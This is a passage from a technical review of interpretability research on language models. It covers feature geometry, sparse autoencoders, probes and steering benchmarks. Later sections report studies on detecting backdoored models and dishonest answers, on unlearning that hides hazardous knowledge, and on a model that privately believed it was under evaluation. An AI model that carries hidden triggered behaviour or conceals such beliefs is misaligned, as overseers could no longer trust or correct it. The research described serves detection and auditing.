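$$\phi\cdot W h(c) = g(f(c)) \quad\text{for every } c,$$

where $g$ turns the feature's value into a number. Setting $w = W^\top\phi$ gives $w\cdot h(c) = g(f(c))$. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, their activations have the same dot product with $w$, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to $w$. Everything that $\phi$ recovers about the feature therefore lies along one direction, which doesn't depend on the context.

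The proof is short because most of the conclusion is in the definition, which counts a feature as communicable only if a linear map can recover it in every context. The theorem doesn't show that a model has to store its concepts in that form. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that activations are sums of feature directions and that linear probes can recover the features. The theorem is only about the second claim. MLP layers also apply a nonlinearity to what they read, so they can use information that no single dot product recovers.

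An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the architecture matters. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the unembedding. The model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. The probe worked only with some random seeds, when the model arranged the numbers in circles. A linear output layer therefore pushes a model towards linearly readable answers, but a transformer can hold an answer in another form when the next step is nonlinear. In the middle of a language model, the next step is often an MLP layer, which is nonlinear.

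They also tested whether a word's own activation supplies the direction for its concept. In Llama 3 8B, they used the activations for country names to classify phrases that refer to a country without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head was right 83% of the time with five countries, 84% with six kinds of animal and 52% with six emotions. Reporting only the best head inflates these figures, but they are well above chance.

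### Days and months in circles

The theorem allows a feature to occupy a subspace of several dimensions, and a circle needs only two. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A circular feature passes this test, because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for its vertical one.

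To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week formed a circle, in order, in one group, as did the months and the years of the 20th century in two others. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, but such groups were rare. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined measure of irreducibility, and Engels and colleagues could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups.

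They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". A linear probe with two outputs learned to map the activation on the day's token to the point

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

for day number $\alpha$. They moved this point to another day's position and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole activation from a prompt with the other day. The two coordinates therefore carry nearly everything these models use about which day the prompt mentions.

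A smooth circle through the seven days of the week suggests that the positions between them also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that it represents time. The shift was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of about the same size.

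They also steered the day's activation in prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day outside the circle's plane.

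For prompts that are uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. As the prompt became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre rather than around the circle towards the other day. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

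Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, which helps explain why earlier work considered the circle continuous. Layer 28 is so close to the output that little computation is left to turn an intermediate position into one day or another. The result may be specific to weekdays, since there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

### Numbers as several circles at once

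*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that GPT-2 XL's embeddings of numbers have strong periodic components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Models trained on addition from scratch were less accurate, but giving them the pre-trained number embeddings fixed this.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted the activation for a number $a$ with one straight line and four circles:

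$$h(a) \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

The matrix $C$ turns these nine numbers into a vector with the same number of dimensions as the residual stream. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one position on the circle with period 10, so this circle represents the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

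Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36°, so 27 is at 252° and 15 is at 180°. The sum is 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position for a last digit of 2. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 97.2° and 54°, which add up to 151.2°, the position for 42. The answer could be read from the period-100 circle alone, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart on it, and circles with shorter periods separate them much more clearly.

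To test whether models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activation with the formula's fit to the right number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.2, while substituting the full activation raised it by 8.3. The first nine principal components raised it by only 6.1, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.1. A fit to numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. But the principal components did better than the formula on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving $x - a = 0$, so the circles are probably not all that the model represents about a number.

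### Calendar sums and layer depth

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Since the months form a circle, a model could instead get the answer by turning that circle halfway round.

Researchers looked for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between two prompts, with predictable effects on the answer. At the last token, swapping the starting month worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18, but much less often just after it. From that point on, they could swap the answer instead. They also copied activations between ordinary sums and calendar questions. Copying from "6+8=" made the model answer February to any question about months. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made it output 14, or sometimes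 114, but never a month. On some questions that the model answered wrongly, its activations still contained the right sum. For "twenty months after October", it had often reached 30 but failed to convert it into a month.

Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, do most of this addition. They form clusters by period, and each cluster writes to the circle with the same period. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to the wrong answers next to the correct one.

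This result is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation on the day's own token. The model can get the starting day from the circle there and still convert it to a number before adding. But the result means that finding a circle isn't evidence that the model computes by rotating it. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about adding time, so other models may add differently.

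The model also represents the answer differently at different depths. At layer 18 the answer is a sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A probe for the circle of months or days can't reliably detect the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. Someone who used only that probe would conclude that the model computes the answer several layers later than it does. GPT-J goes through similar stages in ordinary addition. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into scores for the output tokens.

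### Hierarchies of categories

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so we can't get its direction by subtracting one side of a contrast from the other, as we can with "king" and "queen". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the linear representation hypothesis to categories like this. Park, Choe and colleagues predict that a subcategory's vector is its parent's vector plus a perpendicular vector that specifies the subcategory. For example, if "animal" is $(1, 0)$, "bird" could be $(1, 1)$ and "fish" $(1, -1)$. Steering from "bird" to "fish" then leaves the "animal" coordinate at 1. Sets of alternatives form simplices, which are triangles for three categories and tetrahedra for four.

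They tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, taking the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Subcategories did differ from their parents in nearly perpendicular directions. But the forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't.

A small example shows how that could happen. Take four words with perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that no word is more similar to one than to another. Call all four "animals" and the first two "birds", and represent each category by the average of its words. Then

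$$\text{animal} = \tfrac14(1,1,1,1), \qquad \text{bird}-\text{animal} = \tfrac14(1,1,-1,-1),$$

and the dot product of these two vectors is exactly 0. The right angle comes from averaging over nested sets and would appear for any two words we called birds. The published method for estimating category vectors is more elaborate, but a good control should use random sets of words nested in the same way. Comparing a category with a randomly chosen parent is less informative, because that parent usually won't contain the category's words.

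Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a different explanation for the near-perpendicular pattern, based on which words occur together in text. Words that are close in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other. Nava and Wyart assumed that this tendency falls exponentially with distance in the hierarchy and derived the word vectors that would result. These vectors reproduced the pattern without a language model.

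Their theory also predicts that the leading principal components should separate broad categories before narrow ones. For a set of organisms, one component should separate animals from plants, and the next two should separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. Nava and Wyart found this order in simple word vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The hierarchy is therefore real, but it can arise without a special mechanism for categories. Since they didn't intervene on the model, their results don't show whether it uses the right angles.

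Most of this evidence comes from the unembedding, which has one vector per token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead studies activations, using a linear map from a concept at an earlier layer to its category at a later one. It can therefore include names that span several tokens, such as Babe Ruth, whose category is baseball player.

### How a dictionary breaks up a curve

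*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B represents continuous quantities. Activations for temperatures, ages and years lay along curves, and those for colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Such shapes are usually called manifolds. Steering from one value to another changed the output smoothly, for example when the model had to name a colour from its code. The results for weekdays suggest repeating this test at earlier layers before concluding that every intermediate point has a meaning.

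A sparse autoencoder has an incentive to divide such a shape into pieces. Suppose activations lie evenly around the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once. The L1 penalty at each point is $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages 1.27. With $n$ evenly spaced latents, each point is a sum of its two nearest ones, and the average penalty is

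$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

The penalty is 1.05 for 8 latents and 1.01 for 16, and it keeps falling as $n$ grows, even though four latents were already enough for perfect reconstruction. A ReLU encoder can't produce exactly these latent strengths for $n$ above 4, but it can come close by letting more latents overlap. TopK training has no L1 penalty, but a tight limit on active latents has a similar effect. With only one active latent allowed, going from 4 latents to 16 reduces the squared error from 18% to about 1%.

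In the dictionary of 16 latents, each one is active on only an eighth of the circle. If the circle represented the time of year, the top passages for one latent might all be about late April, with nothing to suggest that the latent belongs to a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on a plain circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss until the SAEs had dozens. It warns that an SAE might use up its latents on common curves like this and miss rarer features.

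A linear probe can still do very well on the circle. If the seven days are unit vectors at equal angles, about 51° apart, projecting onto Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore identifies Wednesday perfectly, even though Wednesday shares its two dimensions with six other days. Steering with the same direction can fail despite the probe's accuracy, because adding Wednesday's vector to Monday's gives a vector that points exactly at Tuesday.

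Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The results fell between two extremes, one where a few latents span the whole shape and one where many latents each cover a separate piece. All five kinds needed many more latents to capture a shape than the shape had dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit, and others followed the decade. This resembles the periodic representation of numbers, so some of the apparent fragmentation may reflect how the model itself represents years.

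### Putting the pieces back together

Engels and colleagues grouped latents whose directions were similar, but two latents on distant parts of the same curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates would predict. In a small test on the three latents most closely tied to each of colours, days and temperature, this method recovered the right groups, but grouping by direction did not. Applied to the whole dictionary, it also found a group that nobody had looked for, which seems to represent how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

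Another option is to change the latents themselves. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents that multiply linear readings together. Such a latent can compute $x^2 + y^2$, which has the same value all the way around a circle, so in principle it could respond to the whole shape. The paper describes its best pictures as cherry-picked. One of the first few latents had words like "global" and "international" on one side and "believe" and "feel" on the other, so these latents can also mix unrelated concepts, as single neurons do.

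### Concepts shared across languages

If a model represents a text's meaning separately from its language, the same latent should respond to a passage and its translation. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did this, but a few striking examples can't show how common such latents are. The bridge is also an easy case because it is famous and people write about it in many languages.

Models also represent the language of a text. Saurez and colleagues used the activations for the names of six languages to identify examples of each, and the best attention head was right 88–98% of the time in four models. A better test of sharing between languages would run many translated passages through a model, count the latents active in both versions, and compare that count with the count for unrelated passages in the two languages. It would also need to cover several layers, since representations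 can change a lot between layers, as the calendar sums show.

### What counts as a feature

Many of the shapes above need a plane or a slightly larger subspace instead of a single direction, which Olah considered a minor change to the linear representation hypothesis. Fewer studies have tested the claim Olah thought mattered far more, that features add. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) reduced the reconstruction error of an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B by 23% by adding a correction computed from the SAE's own latents. Claflin presents this as evidence that features interact nonlinearly, but the terms that multiply latents together made up only 4.5% of the correction, so in this model, at least, features combine mostly by addition.

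Counting the features is harder. The days of the week could be seven features or one feature in a plane, and a wide dictionary might divide them into more. Bhalla and colleagues want interpretability to treat whole geometric objects as its basic units. That makes sense for a quantity like temperature if intermediate values affect what the model does, but the evidence for weekdays favours seven states. In Llama 3.1 8B, later layers respond to the layer 2 representation of the day as one of seven states, while the MLP at layer 18 uses a number. A claim about a feature is therefore much clearer if it specifies which later part of the model uses the feature, and in what form.

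## Probes, dictionaries and neurons compared on detection and steering

If the latents of a sparse dictionary are close to the concepts a model uses, they should make those concepts easier to detect and change. Researchers can test this without settling what a feature is, because detection tasks have labelled answers and a steered model's output can be graded. Since 2025, several groups have compared sparse dictionaries with simpler methods on detection and steering, and the simpler methods have done better in most of these comparisons.

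### Detection when labels are scarce, skewed or wrong

The latents are computed from the activation, so a probe on the latents can't have more information than a probe on the activation. But it might learn a concept from fewer labelled texts. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so with only 20 labelled texts, many directions will separate the two classes perfectly, most of them by chance. If one latent already represents the concept, training the probe only requires finding that latent and setting a threshold.

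In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this head start on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token, after layer 20. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They also trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to decision trees and small neural networks, on the raw activations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

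They tested what someone who already had the five ordinary methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best score on validation data, then measured that method on test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score.

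Adding an SAE probe to the options can hurt because validation scores are noisy. Suppose the best ordinary probe has a true AUC of 0.90 and the SAE probe 0.88, and each validation score is off by about 0.02. The SAE probe then wins validation by luck about 24% of the time, which lowers the chosen probe's AUC by 0.005 on average. Any real advantages on other tasks did not make up for this loss.

The harder conditions should have suited the latents better. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes won validation on up to 40 tasks in some of these settings, but on average they never gave a meaningful improvement. (With flipped labels the validation data is unreliable too, so there they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

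Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test text on eight tasks, for instance by translating it or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often generalised worse to the altered text than logistic regression did, partly because some latents separated the training data only by coincidence. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the eight latents that best separated the training data included one for mentions of living rooms and one for equipment in scientific experiments. When OpenAI's o1 ranked the eight by relevance and the probe used only the top one, the probe's AUC on the altered text rose by 0.024. The same procedure added 0.052 on a second task. On a third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents.

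Among the dictionaries tested, those with more active latents per token gave better probes, and width made little difference. This fits poorly with the idea that sparsity isolates concepts. A less sparse code preserves more of the activation, which seems to have mattered more for detection than sparsity did.

The main comparison used only the last token, so it could miss a latent that fires in the middle of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried probes that use every token. SAE latents looked promising in that test, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers improved the ordinary probes as well. This is a good reason to distrust earlier successes against weaker baselines.

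Other evaluations from 2025 reached similar conclusions. According to Tiwari and colleagues, results from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), showed that improvements on the usual training measures don't reliably carry over to practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks, including detecting harmful intent. By December, Smith and other members of the team were describing a change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems on which they could measure progress directly.

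### Better codes from the same activations

These results might show that sparse codes are useless for detection, or only that SAEs produce poor ones. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue for the second explanation. An SAE's encoder computes each latent in a single step. Classical sparse coding instead searches, separately for every activation, for the small set of dictionary directions that best rebuilds it:

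$$h^\star = \arg\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert y - Wh\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the activation and the columns of $W$ are the dictionary. Their method learns the dictionary with the same kind of search, alternating between improving the codes and improving $W$.

They expected the difference to show up on new combinations of concepts. Suppose that in training, concept 1 always appears with concept 2, and concept 2 otherwise appears with concept 3. A probe for concept 1 can partly rely on the absence of concept 3, and may then fail when concepts 1 and 3 first appear together. On artificial activations with a known dictionary, the search classified new combinations with about 97% accuracy. With a dictionary it had to learn, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, the learned dictionaries were poor and the linear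 probe did better.

The experiments also show that the SAE's dictionary is at fault. Replacing only the encoder with the search barely improved recovery, because the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong and choosing among them differently could not correct them.

The differences were much smaller on real activations. These tests used a logistic probe on each kind of code for eight text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the profession in a biography.

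| Accuracy (%) | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| Search with a learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, the search beat the SAE on all eight datasets, which would happen by chance one time in 256. Its lead over raw activations is much less certain. It was ahead on six of the eight datasets, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in seven. On Pythia, its lead of 0.17 points is about as large as the uncertainty. The test texts came from the same sources as the training texts, so the experiment doesn't include the new combinations where the method is supposed to excel. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. For now, better sparse coding seems to remove most of the penalty for using a dictionary but to give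 little reason to use one.

### A handful of positive examples

Someone who monitors a model for rare misbehaviour may have three examples of it and thousands of ordinary transcripts. Tests with scarce data usually shrink both classes together, which discards most of the ordinary examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, kept the ordinary examples and trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from those of Llama 3.3 70B. The dishonest answers came from a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict its stated beliefs.

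With one to ten positive examples, using all the negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised the AUC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

The difference-of-means direction shows why extra negatives help, and why the help is limited. If individual activations vary with variance $\sigma^2$ along some irrelevant direction, then the variance of the estimated difference is

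$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

Five examples of each class give a variance of $0.4\,\sigma^2$. Five positives and 1,750 negatives give $0.2\,\sigma^2$, the same as ten of each. So for this simple probe, adding any number of negatives to equal-sized classes reduces the variance no more than doubling both classes would. Going from 100 of each to 100 positives and 1,750 negatives also nearly halves the variance, but it was already small.

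Adding enough synthetic spam from GPT-4o-mini to double the positive set also helped, raising AUC by 0.026. Adding ten or twenty times as much did worse, probably because the probes learned GPT-4o-mini's style.

Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the gains partly disappeared when the probes were tested on text messages instead of emails. There, the probes trained with many negatives had an AUC only 0.012 higher, and they caught slightly fewer spam messages at a false alarm rate of 1%. Still, latents were expected to have an advantage in this setting, and training the probes with many negatives gave them a good part of that advantage.

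### Steering on AxBench

To compare steering methods, someone has to decide what counts as success. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took lists of 500 concepts for each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A judge model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: whether the concept was there, whether the answer still addressed the request, and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean,

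$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f},$$

so an answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero anywhere scores 0. That punishes weak steering, which leaves the concept out, and also very strong steering, which leaves in nothing else. The model that described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge would have had trouble with the second criterion.

Except for the SAEs, the methods that work on activations learned a direction for each concept from 144 examples, half with the concept and half without. GPT-4o-mini and the steered model wrote these examples. The benchmark also included two stronger methods, which were asking for the concept in the prompt and finetuning the model. Finetuning either updated all the model's weights or trained a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA).

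Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs did worse than a simple difference of means. The same benchmark also tested detection, with negative examples that used the right word in the wrong sense. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and SAEs again weren't competitive.

Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for each concept from the labelled examples and trains it for detection and steering at once. It was competitive with the best methods on both, so linear steering itself wasn't the problem. Many of these concepts had a direction that worked well, but it wasn't the direction of the latent with the matching label.

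An SAE latent's poor score on AxBench may be due more to its label than to the latent itself. AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of the text that activates Gemma Scope latents. GPT-4o-mini generated training examples from each description, so supervised methods learned the described concept, while the SAE had to use the latent that had received the description, even if the description was wrong. Even a correct description of what activates a latent may not match the effect of strengthening it. Cunningham and colleagues' apostrophe latent makes "s" more likely as the next token, so strengthening it should produce more of the letter "s", and a judge looking for apostrophes would give that output no points.

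### What changed when latents won

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right latents, and proposed a score that measures a latent's suitability for steering by its effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this score as one step in a longer procedure in *Steering LLMs?*. In the rest of the title, they respond directly to AxBench with the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

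They first relabelled the latents. They ran Gemma 2 9B over posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and measured the share of each post's tokens on which each latent fired. They then matched latents to the tags users put on their posts, such as "baseball". They scored the matches with a version of $F_1$ that penalises false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

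To steer, they fixed the latent's activation at a chosen value $\alpha$ and left everything else alone, including the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. This amounts to

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i)\,d_i .$$

They tried 20 values of $\alpha$ for each latent and chose the best by cross-validation. They report that AxBench had used one value for all latents.

On several forums, latents chosen this way scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA but below prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen instead took 100 random latents with their original descriptions, their results were about as poor as those Wu and colleagues had reported, so the choice of latents and labels affects the results.

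Selection by output score explains only a small part of the improvement, since removing that step made the results just slightly worse. Changing the sparsity of the dictionary also made little difference. The selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their original descriptions, so the procedure finds better latents as well as writing better labels. A latent that fires consistently on posts about baseball, and rarely on others, usually seems to make the model write about baseball too. This surprised Jørgensen and Hansen, since a latent can correlate with the input without affecting the output.

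The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two scores come from different concepts. The LoRA score is for AxBench's list of automatic descriptions, while the latents' score is for the 50 best matches to short, popular tags. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the tags, which suggests the tags are easier to steer towards. LoRA might also have improved if they had trained it on the tags. A better test would use the same tags for every method.

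In AxBench, every method had to produce a concept chosen in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the concepts their dictionary represents best. Their result shows that some latents are good steering directions, which AxBench had left in doubt, but not that a dictionary will have a good direction for the concept someone needs. The method also gives up much of what made unsupervised dictionaries attractive, because anyone with 50 tagged posts could use them to compute a difference of means.

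SAEs have had mixed results in controlling models elsewhere. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Karvonen and others, who found that, with little labelled data, ablating latents was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code. They also cite Farrell and others, who found that fixing the values of latents related to bioweapons was less effective than existing methods at suppressing a model's knowledge of the subject.

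### When the probe's reading and the model's answer come apart

Supervised directions can fail at steering too. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Anthropic had earlier found that simple probes, built from a few general questions, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the same six questions, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction computed from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

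Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements incorrectly, and a truth probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Few latents ranked high both for alignment with this probe and for influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Tiwari and colleagues then removed different sets of 16 latents from the activations and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's output moved.

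| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Most influential by gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The latents most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as far as those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. So a list of the latents closest to a probe's direction may consist of latents that strongly affect the probe's reading but have little effect on the model's answers.

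But the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, is broader than this result, which mostly shows that ranking latents by alignment alone is a poor guide to their effect on behaviour. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The set in the first row, which also comes from the probe but takes account of how strongly each latent fires, flipped nearly as many. A latent with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05 to the probe's reading, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 10 contributes 1, yet a ranking by alignment alone puts the first above the second.

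In a run on 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before any intervention. Removing the 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation made the model answer "False" more often without making it more honest, so a monitor that treated these latents as a switch for deception would be wrong. All these results come from one layer of one model, on a task with two possible answers.

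### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Every method so far, apart from prompting, needs some training. A neuron already has a direction for reading and a direction for writing, and the model itself uses both. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether these directions are enough for detection and steering. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models, based on what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. They then used each neuron's activation as a detector and its output vector for steering.

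The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or semantic search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In steering, they did about as well as trained methods. This fits the results on latents. Labelled examples help most with detection, where a trained probe can weigh many weak signals at once. A good steering direction only has to push the output the right way, and one can check a neuron's output vector for that in advance. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their output, which AxBench did not do for latents. We would learn much more about which unit is better by comparing latents and neurons selected with equal care.

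Kantamneni and colleagues mention earlier work by Chaudhary and Geiger, who found that SAE latents in GPT-2 small were worse than neurons at separating different facts about the same place. This was surprising in 2024, when most researchers assumed that dictionaries improved on neurons.

Neurons are also convenient for auditing a finetuned model, because it still has the same neurons as the original. An auditor can compare each neuron with its earlier version without training a dictionary on either model. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that researchers had deliberately given bad behaviours. Some had backdoors. Others had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad example, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

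They also examined models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge, through something like a backdoor, rather than remove it. A test that only measured the model's answers would have counted these methods as successes. This use of interpretability doesn't depend on beating a probe at classification.

### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

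One defense of dictionaries is that these comparisons test the wrong thing. Training a probe requires a concept that someone has already named, but researchers can use a dictionary to find concepts that nobody had thought of. They can then collect examples of a new concept and train a probe to detect it, so it doesn't matter much if the dictionary's latent is a mediocre detector.

Dictionaries have led to some discoveries. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days, months and years by grouping latents, without labelling any dates. Kantamneni and colleagues list two practical cases from 2024. Marks and others used SAE latents to find and remove a bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann used them to identify undesirable features in a preference model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that such studies each examine one example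 in detail, and that not all compare SAEs with strong alternatives.

Kantamneni and colleagues made that comparison and found a smaller advantage for SAEs. They used the descriptions of top latents to look for problems in their own datasets, such as wrong labels and accidental differences between the classes. They found problems this way, but simple methods without an SAE gave similar results. This tests hypothesis generation fairly directly, though on data that people can read for themselves. Dictionaries might do better when the surprising thing is in the model and leaves little trace in the text.

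Searching a dictionary also produces many false leads. Suppose someone searches for latents that fire more often in one set of transcripts than in another. If each of 131,072 latents has a one in a thousand chance of passing the threshold by luck, about 130 will pass even when the sets don't differ. Retesting on fresh transcripts will remove most of those, but not latents that track a superficial difference between the sets. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ma and others, which found that latents selected by contrasting reasoning with other text often respond to words associated with reasoning rather than to the reasoning itself.

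*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to dictionaries for discovery, replacing the list of latents with a paragraph of ordinary text. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. Neither this method nor an SAE requires labels, but with an SAE someone has to work out afterwards what the latents stand for.

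Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The method was also tested on a benchmark in which an automated investigator must identify what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

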